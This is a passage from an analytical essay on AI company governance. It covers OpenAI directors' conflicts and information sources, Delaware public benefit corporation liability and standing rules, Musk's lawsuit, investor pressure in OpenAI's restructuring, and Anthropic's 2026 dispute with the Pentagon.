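| Sierra, which makes AI customer-service software | Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is its chief executive | Sierra is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" |

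Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI add up to more than $2 billion, most of it in Helion. The $20 billion is the value of the Cerebras contract. It is a poor guide to what the three men might gain, since the campaigners give no figure for the men's shares. The campaigners don't put a value on Taylor's interest in Sierra either.

The campaigners call this "a pattern of self-dealing", which goes further than the evidence they cite. OpenAI needs huge amounts of chips and electricity, and a contract with an insider's company can be fair or even favourable. But Zilis testified that a possible deal with Helion "felt super out of left field", since Helion had no official product yet and both Altman and Brockman had invested in it.

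An outsider judging the deals would need to know who negotiated them, who approved them and what information the approvers had. When OpenAI published the summary of WilmerHale's review in March 2024, it also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. The campaigners' account of the three companies does not mention whether Altman or D'Angelo recused himself from the Cerebras decision, and it includes no statement from OpenAI on the question. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to scrutinise Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. Neither the investigation nor the request is a finding of wrongdoing.

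A director with no particular deal to hide may still like the prospect of growth. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### Repairs to the board itself

The simplest fix is to give independent directors their own staff and money. In 2023, OpenAI's independent directors had to ask Sutskever for screenshots. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he gathered evidence for about a year. He sent his memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. The new board was able to pay WilmerHale to investigate the firing. WilmerHale had an easier task because it did not have to hide its inquiry from the chief executive. Still, the contrast suggests that professional investigators could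 have told the old directors which of Sutskever's allegations were true before they acted on them.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a listed company's board can already hire its own advisers at the company's expense. A safety committee could have the same right. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires the Foundation to staff and fund its safety committee properly, though *OpenAI Report Card* notes that outside critics have questioned whether the Foundation does so.

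A budget would not give the directors' staff access to models and internal messages, so the board would have to secure that access separately. A chief executive who expects directors to investigate him may also volunteer less information. That would have mattered little at OpenAI in 2023, but if a chief executive is already candid, the prospect of investigation could damage a good working relationship with the board.

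An internal audit team reporting to the board would address the narrower problem of whether the company follows its own rules. Such a team could have checked in an afternoon whether GPT-4 Turbo went through its review, a question that years of litigation did not settle. The best evidence for this approach comes from accounting. In 2002, internal auditors led by Cynthia Cooper at the telecommunications company WorldCom uncovered $3.8 billion in false accounting and reported it to the board's audit committee, although the finance chief had asked them to postpone their work.

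Cooper's team could check WorldCom's books against accounting standards and show that the company had recorded ordinary expenses as assets. An auditor of AI safety has much less to check against. If the chief executive considered the panel's advice and accepted the remaining risk anyway, an auditor would have to report that he complied with the Preparedness Framework. Internal auditors would notice if a review was skipped, but they would not catch a reckless decision that followed the procedure.

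In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors work on site, under protocols that cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. This could give directors a second account to compare with the executives' briefings. However, OpenAI set up the pilot itself, and the programme is too new to have shown whether the board will receive bad news from it in time to act.

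Employees can also pass on information without going through their managers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee may report a suspected violation and may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the panel's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. OpenAI promises to investigate reports, but the framework does not commit it to sending them to directors. In March 2024, OpenAI also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

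In the earlier example, directors heard about 41 percent of serious concerns. If a direct channel, such as a hotline, independently brought them 30 percent, they would hear about 59 percent. The gain would be smaller if employees were most afraid to report the concerns that managers were most inclined to suppress, which may well be the case. Even Sutskever, a co-founder with a board seat, worried about leaks, so a junior researcher with unsold shares would need to trust the hotline a good deal before using it.

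Direct channels also bring in rumours and misunderstandings. Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now saw second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". The board would need its own investigators to check such reports, so a hotline is much more useful if the board also has a staff and budget.

Recusal rules apply when a director stands to gain from a particular decision. Delaware law gives some protection to a contract with a director's other company if disinterested directors approve it knowing the material facts. OpenAI's 2019 voting rule covered directors' stakes in its own partnership but not their shares in suppliers. These rules depend on directors disclosing their interests, and OpenAI's former directors worried that Altman was not disclosing potential conflicts to them.

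A recusal rule also works poorly when a conflict slightly affects many of the company's decisions. D'Angelo was a member of the safety committee in 2024 when it gained authority to delay releases. Cerebras is likely to sell more chips if OpenAI grows faster, so a Cerebras shareholder has some interest in OpenAI releasing models on schedule. The effect on D'Angelo may be negligible, but an ordinary recusal rule would let him vote on whether to delay a model because the vote isn't about Cerebras. Requiring safety committee directors to sell their shares in suppliers would remove this conflict, though it would put off some candidates with industry experience.

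Technical expertise helps directors question the information they receive. For example, OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because refusals can hide what the model can do. Christiano or Zico Kolter, the machine-learning researcher who chairs the safety committee, would know to ask whether staff had done this, but a banker might not. Expertise is less useful when directors are missing an ordinary fact, such as whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its review.

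## Who can sue a board, and for what

Directors who know about a danger and have no personal reason to ignore it may still worry about lawsuits. Investors may sue them over the lost money if they hold back a profitable model. If they release it, a lawsuit would have to come from somebody who cares about the mission, and very few people have standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim to court).

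Investors in ordinary companies sometimes win these cases. eBay owned about 28 percent of craigslist, a classified advertising site whose two controlling shareholders wanted to run it as a community service and to stop eBay from changing that. They adopted a plan that would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if eBay bought more shares. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the plan because directors of a for-profit company could not use such a defence for a purpose unrelated to the company's value to stockholders. OpenAI's founders avoided this restriction by putting a charity in charge.

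### The investors' threats of 2023

After OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, some investors considered suing them. The investors could afford good lawyers and, for a few days, seemed at risk of losing their entire investment, but a lawsuit would probably still have failed.

The investors who wanted to sue OpenAI's directors had bought stakes in a company that OpenAI's nonprofit controlled. The directors sat on the nonprofit's board and owed their duties to its charitable purpose. OpenAI had also warned investors in its contracts that the mission came before profit. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quotes Sam Altman telling Musk, about the 2019 structure, that investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit".

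By 2023, OpenAI's investors held stakes in a limited liability company. Delaware lets the owners of such a company agree to reduce or remove its managers' fiduciary duties. The only duty they cannot remove is the basic one to carry out the contract in good faith. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI's directors could put the mission ahead of profits despite any duties they owed to investors.

The investors' best argument would have been that the directors were not pursuing the mission at all. If a director had voted to fire Altman to help a competitor or act on a personal grudge, the warnings in the contracts would have been no defence. The investors' lawyers could have asked about the merger talks with Anthropic that weekend, but those took place after the firing, and WilmerHale's review found that the directors had acted within their discretion. Investors would also have needed a loss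 to sue over, and most of their loss disappeared when Altman returned and the employees' share sale went ahead.

So the threats to sue had little legal force. They may still have frightened the directors, who could have faced years of depositions over an unpaid or barely paid job. But a lawsuit would have taken far longer than the staff's threat to leave, which ended the dispute in two days.

The investors' position has changed since. In October 2025 they became stockholders of a PBC, and a PBC's directors do owe duties to stockholders.

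### How the statute shields directors

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and its stated public benefit, but does not specify how much weight each should get. If postponing a launch by three months would cost $3 billion and, in the staff's opinion, lower the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, the directors may either postpone it or go ahead.

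Under section 365, the directors satisfy their duty whether they launch or delay, as long as they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A suit against either decision would almost certainly fail. An investor who objects to the delay would have to show that no sensible person would give up $3 billion to halve the risk, and a safety-minded stockholder who objects to the launch would have to show that no sensible person would accept a 2 percent risk to earn that money.

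"Disinterested" is also a weaker requirement than it sounds, because the law generally does not treat owning stock, the most common financial motive for releasing a model, as a conflict. Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when she balances profit against the public interest, unless it would at an ordinary company. A director with $50 million in shares can therefore vote to launch and still count as disinterested. The rule exists because companies commonly pay directors in stock, and without it hardly any PBC director could claim the statute's protection.

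Directors who breach their duty may not have to pay damages. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company waive, in its charter, its directors' personal liability for damages. The waiver covers even gross carelessness, but not disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law, or an improper personal benefit.

A plaintiff might try to avoid the waiver by arguing that directors who ignored the public benefit had acted in bad faith. Section 365(c) blocks most such arguments. If the directors had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance the three interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of the waiver, unless the charter provides otherwise. A company that wanted its directors to be personally liable for neglecting the mission could therefore say so in its charter. Few directors would want to serve on those terms, and those who did might block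 any release that carried even a slight risk.

The waiver covers only damages, so a stockholder can still ask a judge to order the directors to do something or stop doing it. An order might be more useful than damages to somebody worried about a dangerous model, but to block the model's release, the stockholder would have to learn of it beforehand and meet the test in section 365.

### Two percent, or two million dollars

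Many suits against directors are derivative, meaning that a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Delaware requires no minimum holding for a derivative suit at an ordinary corporation, according to the legal casebook publisher H2O. But Section 367 requires plaintiffs suing over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty to own together at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

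This matters a great deal at companies as large as the AI developers. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) put OpenAI's value at about $852 billion in May 2026, when its shares were still unlisted, so 2 percent would be about $17 billion. Only a handful of investors could hold that much, and none of them invested in order to slow OpenAI down.

For a listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million is always the lower figure. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price, plaintiffs needed 24,097 shares to reach $2 million. They can pool their holdings, so a thousand people with 25 shares each, worth $2,075 per person, would qualify. The number of shares required depends on the price on the day they sue. If the price halved to $41.50,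 they would need 48,193 shares, so the rule is hardest to meet after the price falls, when investors are most likely to be angry.

A stock market listing allows people who couldn't sue before, such as a group of employees or a charity concerned about AI risk, to buy shares and become eligible to sue. To bring a derivative suit, they must have owned stock at the time of the decision they are challenging. They must normally also ask the board to bring the suit itself, or explain why asking would be pointless. Investors who think the company spends too much on safety can sue under the same rules, and they probably far outnumber shareholders concerned about AI risk in a listed company.

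Outsiders also need information. Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least once every two years on its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has done. The directors choose both the objectives and the standards. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. Because reports can be two years apart, a stockholder might first read about a decision on an AI model long after the model had reached users.

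### Why attorneys general enforce a charity's purpose

None of these rules helps a member of the public who owns no stock, since PBC directors owe no duty to the people who stand to benefit. A charity's directors do owe a duty to its purpose, but the public usually cannot enforce it. If OpenAI's purpose is to benefit humanity, everyone is a beneficiary, and a court that let any beneficiary sue could face frivolous suits and suits from competitors as well as serious complaints. The law instead gives the state's attorney general the job of enforcing the duty, but attorneys general have small staffs, many charities to oversee, and many other responsibilities.

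Courts have made some exceptions. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In *Holt*, a dispute over a medical college, the state's supreme court let trustees sue as well, partly because it doubted that the attorney general could handle enforcement alone. It saw little risk of harassing lawsuits from trustees, who are few and are responsible for the charity's affairs. By the same reasoning, a charity's director can usually sue her fellow directors. A director who resigns to settle a dispute, as OpenAI's did in 2023, probably gives up this right.

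Donors are a harder case. In 2005 a California court allowed a donor to sue over a gift to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The money was to go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the donor's conditions. Under an influential 1959 summary of trust law, donors could not sue, but under its 2012 successor they could. Gonzalez Rogers relied on the newer version when she ruled that Musk could sue OpenAI. She applied California law even though OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, because its offices, assets and most of its activities are in California. Donors to a charity based elsewhere might find it harder to sue.

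Even under her approach, most donors have no case. A gift to a hospital creates a trust if it is made "to support medical research", but not if it is made for the hospital's general purposes. Someone who gave OpenAI $1,000 because they liked its mission would therefore need to show that they gave it for a specific purpose. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's decision to convert.

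Former employees may know more than any donor about whether a laboratory has kept to its mission, but that knowledge does not give them standing to sue. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes how a group of former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, could only file a friend-of-the-court brief in Musk's case. This let them give the judge their views but not ask her to order anything.

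The attorneys general of California and Delaware did have power over OpenAI's restructuring. As Lawfare explained, they had to decide whether the plan fitted the mission in OpenAI's articles of incorporation. They approved it in October 2025 after OpenAI accepted their terms.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most serious private attempt to enforce an AI company's mission. He sued in August 2024, after giving OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly by turning OpenAI into a closed, for-profit business, and that Microsoft had knowingly helped. He also accused Altman and Brockman of fraud, but by the end of the trial only the trust and enrichment claims against them remained.

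Some of the evidence counted against OpenAI. After creating its for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The profit cap was so high that investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the remainder. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in private notes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting without him. Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans.

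OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had donated the money without conditions, had supported a for-profit arm, and was suing to hurt a competitor of xAI, his own company. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was now worth about $200 billion.

In early 2025, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion before trial. She refused, writing that whether his gifts had created a trust was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She indicated that she would be inclined to stop the conversion if the gifts had created a trust.

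In a three-week trial, Musk sought up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft and asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. The money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and decided unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

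The deadline for Musk to sue depended on when the alleged harm occurred and when he knew, or should have known, about it. He had three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. Based on his filing date, OpenAI had to show that the harm occurred before 5 August 2021 for the first claim and before 5 August 2022 for the second, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI argued that he had stopped his regular donations in 2017 and had known about the for-profit arm since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

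The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, The Decoder (2026) reported. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped. They also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff should count against him. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality". William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called it "a substantive one" because he thought it showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Savitt has a point about the delay, which the jurors evidently thought Musk could have avoided. But he also told reporters, incorrectly, that the jury had found OpenAI to be a mission-driven nonprofit.

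Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His case also includes antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. Swift and Wilts (2026) report in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that he won an order in July 2026 that could lead the court to consider those claims, but they doubt the claims will get far with this judge. Winning on them would not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose.

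Time limits are a particular problem for anyone trying to enforce a mission, because companies usually drift away from one gradually. A donor who had sued over the capped-profit company in 2019 would have heard that the nonprofit was still in control and that investors' returns were still limited. By 2023 the change was much easier to prove, but it was too late to sue. The deadline starts to run once a donor has reason to suspect a breach, so a donor who pays close attention runs out of time sooner. California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to bring this kind of claim, which suits slow change much better.

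A verdict for Musk also would not have established that OpenAI was developing AI dangerously. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety. She said that a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial". Charity law is much more useful for tracing where the money and the patents went than for judging whether a particular model was safe to release.

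### Goldblatt's inverted benefit corporation

Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI has used Delaware's public benefit corporation statute backwards. Delaware wrote the statute for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose. The directors of a clothing company, for example, start with a duty to make money for shareholders, and the statute protects them if they spend some of it on safer factories. OpenAI's directors started with a duty to the mission, and the statute now protects them if they give up some of it for money.

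Goldblatt thinks the liability waiver fails in a similar way. It lets the clothing company's directors be generous without fear of having to repay shareholders, but at OpenAI it excuses decisions to favour revenue over safety, which are the ones that most need policing. He adds that courts have no benchmark for judging the balance. The clothing company can at least calculate what its safer factories cost, but nobody can calculate how much benefit to humanity OpenAI gave up by launching a model in May rather than August.

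Goldblatt seems right about the statute on its own, but OpenAI's charter departs from it on safety and security. Fried and Reiter explain that OpenAI's directors must ignore investors' interests entirely on these questions. Section 365 protects decisions that involve balancing interests, which the charter does not allow here. If directors knowingly released a model they thought unsafe because investors wanted the revenue, they would breach an explicit duty. A court could well call that bad faith, which the waiver does not cover, so the charter's safety clause largely corrects the inversion for that decision.

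The clause does less for decisions that are harder to classify. Directors might treat a launch date, or the share of computing power that goes to safety research, as an ordinary business matter and weigh profit as usual. Even directors who consider only the mission can still take money into account, reasoning that OpenAI needs revenue to stay at the frontier and that humanity is better off with OpenAI there than with a less careful competitor. A judge would have great difficulty telling directors who sincerely believe this from directors who just want the revenue.

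Another gap is that a waiver would normally protect careless directors from damages, because directors who accept a reassuring briefing without asking enough questions have not knowingly put investors first. Given how OpenAI's directors get their information, carelessness is probably more likely than deliberate betrayal.

The clause may also be invalid. Under Section 365, a PBC's directors "shall" balance three interests, including the stockholders', and a Delaware charter cannot contradict Delaware law. An investor could argue that the clause does so by requiring directors to give stockholders no weight. OpenAI could reply that the statute leaves the weights open and that every investor bought stock on these terms. The second argument seems fairer, but a judge might not find it decisive.

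Goldblatt thinks a stricter statute would still not cover steady commercial pressure that never results in a formal decision for the board, or executives who act without the board. He thinks the most a structure can do is make failures visible and damaging enough for someone outside to respond.

It is hard to say who would sue to enforce OpenAI's safety clause. The clause requires directors to ignore investors, so investors have little reason to enforce it. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, well above the 2 percent threshold for suing. However, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing themselves. If they neglected the Foundation's charitable purpose, the attorneys general could sue them.

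## How the need for money, competition and governments wear a structure down

Directors can also lawfully give up a mission's protections by agreeing to changes that others ask for. A company that trains advanced AI needs new money every year or so, and its funders can ask for different terms each time. The safeguard may therefore fail gradually, through a series of agreed changes.

### Why people paid in shares want a looser mission

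*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who own large stakes in a company's future profits. Employees on a plain salary tend to dislike big gambles, because they gain little if a gamble succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails. Owning shares gives them more to gain. If a hypothetical release has a 90 percent chance of raising the company's value by half and a 10 percent chance of destroying it, an engineer without shares has almost nothing to gain, but one with $2 million in shares gains $700,000 on average (90 percent of $1 million, less 10 percent of $2 million), and people with her skills find new jobs quickly. Neither engineer's expected gain accounts for harm to people outside the company.

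Startups pay in shares because they rarely earn enough to pay scarce researchers in cash, and because banks avoid lending to businesses that may not survive. OpenAI gave Microsoft a stake for similar reasons, and much of Microsoft's investment probably consisted of computing credits. According to *Amoral Drift*, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

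In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had backed Altman in 2023 as a cash grab, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. One anonymous former employee who had signed the staff's letter told Obsolete that this was a lie and that "people had millions of dollars on the line, myself included", but also said that many colleagues signed because they thought the company would otherwise die.

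*Amoral Drift* considers other ways to pay employees. For example, a company could promise them shares after three years and reduce the number if it had accidents or missed its safety goals. But somebody has to measure safety, and if a board that has itself drifted does the measuring, the condition does little to protect safety. Three years is also too short for a danger that appears after ten, and few researchers would wait ten years for their pay.

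Another idea is to borrow the money and pay staff in cash. Under one proposal, lenders would get their money back only if the company missed its social goals. Under another, lenders would accept low interest, and their loans would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everybody else's holdings. Staff and investors would then lose money by loosening the mission. Both designs need lenders who care enough about the mission to accept poor terms, and *Amoral Drift* doubts that enough exist. Such lenders would have fallen far short of what OpenAI needed by late 2024.

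### Money with a deadline

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and others at a valuation of $157 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change to a for-profit structure within two years. The investors had bought notes that would turn into shares if OpenAI made the change and lifted its cap on their returns, according to NE Herald's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI secures $6.6 billion funding with investment from Microsoft, Nvidia*. OpenAI also told them that the nonprofit would keep a minority stake but its board would no longer direct the company, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time.

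The investors got no votes on the nonprofit's board. The directors could still refuse to restructure, but they would have had to find $6.6 billion at a company that expected to lose more than $5 billion that year. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that on to other investors, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). Obsolete reports that SoftBank could claw back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead. That raised the amount OpenAI could have lost by keeping its old structure to $16.6 billion.

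Investors might not have insisted on repayment, since a bankrupt laboratory could not have repaid them. They would more likely have renegotiated, gaining another chance to ask for concessions. Fried and Reiter cite a related point from the legal scholar Gad Weiss that venture capitalists who pay in stages can use the next payment to push a company to prioritize safety less.

On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would run and control OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI wrote that its board was still evaluating the structure, though by then investors had held their right to repayment for almost three months.

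OpenAI said it needed the change to raise more money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but by 2024 its competitors were spending hundreds of billions, and it said investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The founders had intended this restriction, and OpenAI had warned investors in 2019 that their interests came second.

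It is hard to know how badly OpenAI needed the change. In the May 2025 letter, its lawyers wrote that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of the structure. Obsolete notes that Bloomberg had called the October round oversubscribed. Both could be true, because a round can attract more money than the company sought while other investors stay away. But the letter went to an official who could block OpenAI's plan, so the company had an obvious reason to stress the refusals.

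### Musk's bid and the nonprofit's price

Under the December plan, independent financial advisers would decide how many shares the nonprofit received for giving up control. Every share it received would leave less for investors and staff. The nonprofit's directors were supposed to get a fair price, but they also governed the business on the other side of the deal.

On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors that included xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Fortune (2025) wrote that this was reportedly far more than Altman had planned to pay and that OpenAI would struggle to justify paying the nonprofit less. In January, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, had already asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware in writing to ensure competitive bidding. He said that the charity should be fairly compensated for losing "control over the most transformative technology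 of our time", according to Value the Markets' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*.

OpenAI's board rejected the offer within the week. Fortune (2025) predicted that the bid would still complicate the restructuring, while SoftBank was discussing a price that would value OpenAI at up to $300 billion. Musk had said he would withdraw if OpenAI stopped its conversion, so he may have cared more about blocking a competitor than about buying it, but the amount he bid was useful to the charity whatever his motive.

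Musk's $97.4 billion bid did not settle what the nonprofit's share should be. It was 62 percent of the company's value in October 2024, but only about 32 percent of a $300 billion valuation. The nonprofit eventually received about a quarter of the company, which would have been worth about $75 billion at that valuation. This was less than Musk had offered, but the nonprofit also kept the right to choose the directors, which he had wanted to buy.

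Hart and Zingales worried about a bidder who tempts shareholders to sell a scrupulous company. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors had no duty to take the best price, so they could easily reject Musk's bid. A high price could still have harmed the mission indirectly, because directors can defend selling control of an AI laboratory much more easily if the charity gets a fortune for it.

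### The retreat of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI kept several other parts of the December plan.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's role | Controls the business directly | Owns shares and runs charitable projects | Owns shares, and appoints and dismisses the PBC's directors |
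| Directors' duty | Mission before profit | Balance profit and mission | Balance profit and mission |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |

The new plan pleased investors too. SoftBank's finance chief said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed", according to Obsolete. Altman called the compromise good "enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", while Taylor described it as "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Taylor's and SoftBank's descriptions are hard to reconcile fully. Taylor was right about who appointed the directors, but the cap and the directors' duties probably mattered more to an investor, and SoftBank still got the changes it wanted on both.

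Altman told employees that the cap on investors' profits had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI company, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is a weak argument for removing the cap, because if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, the cap will rarely take anything from investors and they have little reason to demand its removal. They would object if they thought OpenAI had a decent chance of making those profits, which is also when the cap would have benefited the public. Altman's argument works better for recent investors, whose caps were much lower. Some funds may also dislike unusual contracts.

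The attorneys general had to approve the restructuring, so OpenAI had to bargain with officials who cared about the charity, whereas campaigners could only argue their case. After the May announcement, the campaign Not For Private Gain found that five of the six safeguards it had identified in the old structure were still at risk, and that the sixth, the cap, would be removed. Its November 2025 update compared the final terms with the December plan, under which the nonprofit's work would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general had negotiated further, and the final terms gave the nonprofit an explicit safety role.

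### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no state official to help it. After Google bought the company in 2014, its founders negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The founders had sold control before settling how independent DeepMind would be, and they then depended on Google for money and computers. Google already had control, so unlike OpenAI's investors, it did not have to ask a nonprofit to give it up.

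Musk's company xAI gave up its mission status with much less fuss. It registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC, and had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in August 2025 from state records. Few people seem to have noticed, and OpenAI still named xAI as another AGI laboratory with the same legal form in its May 2025 announcement. Since xAI had never been a charity, it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Musk meanwhile sued OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. He filed the first suit in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew it in June and brought the federal case in August.

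### When a less careful rival takes the business

Competition gives directors a defensible reason to relax a company's mission. If a less careful rival takes the business they turn down, as Fried and Reiter expect, the public may end up worse off than if the directors had accepted it.

The argument depends on how likely a rival is to step in. Suppose a careful company would release a product with a 1 percent chance of a serious accident, and a rival would release a similar one with a 3 percent chance. If the rival is certain to release its product, the careful company reduces the risk by going first, assuming its release keeps the rival out. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the rival will step in, refusing leaves a risk of 0.6 percent, which is lower than the 1 percent risk of going first. The two choices are equally risky when the chance is one in three.

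In practice, the careful company's release often does not keep the rival out, and the public then faces the risks from both releases. Directors also have to guess how careful the rival is, and people at every laboratory can believe that theirs is the careful one. If two companies reason this way, both go ahead, and neither learns whether the other would have held back. OpenAI already lets itself relax some safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Still, the argument has some force, because a customer refused by one company can go to another, as the US military did within a day in February 2026.

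### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of Defense did not allow the military to use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

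Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The law already lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. He did not rule out autonomous weapons for ever, but said current models were too unreliable for them. The department had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". It had also threatened to force the company to remove the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei noted that the first threat treated Claude as dangerous and the second as essential.

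The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Common Dreams. This is a serious point, because an elected government answers to voters for its use of force and Anthropic's executives and trustees do not. Amodei agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, but thought a supplier could still decide what to sell.

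On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and President Trump banned the company across the government. Anthropic says the designation lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company made this claim while suing over the damage, so the figure may be too high.

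### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She called it "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors.

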